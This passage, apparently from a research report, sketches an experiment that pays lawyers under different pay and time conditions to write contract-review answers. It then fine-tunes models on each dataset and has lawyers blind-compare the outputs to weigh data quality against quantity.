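The researchers would recruit one group of lawyers and assign them to the four conditions at random. They would reveal the pay and time limit only afterwards, so that higher pay couldn't attract better lawyers. Everyone would receive the full contract and be paid for all the time they used, and software would record how long they worked. The researchers would check for secret AI use in the same way in every condition.

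The researchers would then fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on each dataset several times, to see how much the results vary by chance. Because the datasets cost the same, comparing the results would show a buyer whether 300 careful answers are worth more than 2,400 quick ones. To learn whether a careful answer is better than a quick one, the researchers would also train models on 300 randomly chosen answers from each dataset.

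The test should use requests that real clients sent for their own reasons, with their consent and all the relevant documents. Lawyers would compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which, and would have enough time to read the contract. If two models were equally good, each would win half of the comparisons. With 500 requests, chance alone would typically move that figure by about two percentage points, so the test could detect a win rate of 55% but not one of 51%.

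More time may help only when the pay is high enough to make people use it, or when the style guide lets them include what they find. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight datasets and cost $480,000 for the answers, plus training and grading. A large buyer could afford this, since one founder told Epoch AI that contracts for training environments are often worth a million dollars or more per quarter. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with rubrics in place of written answers, using reinforcement learning and the same clients' requests.
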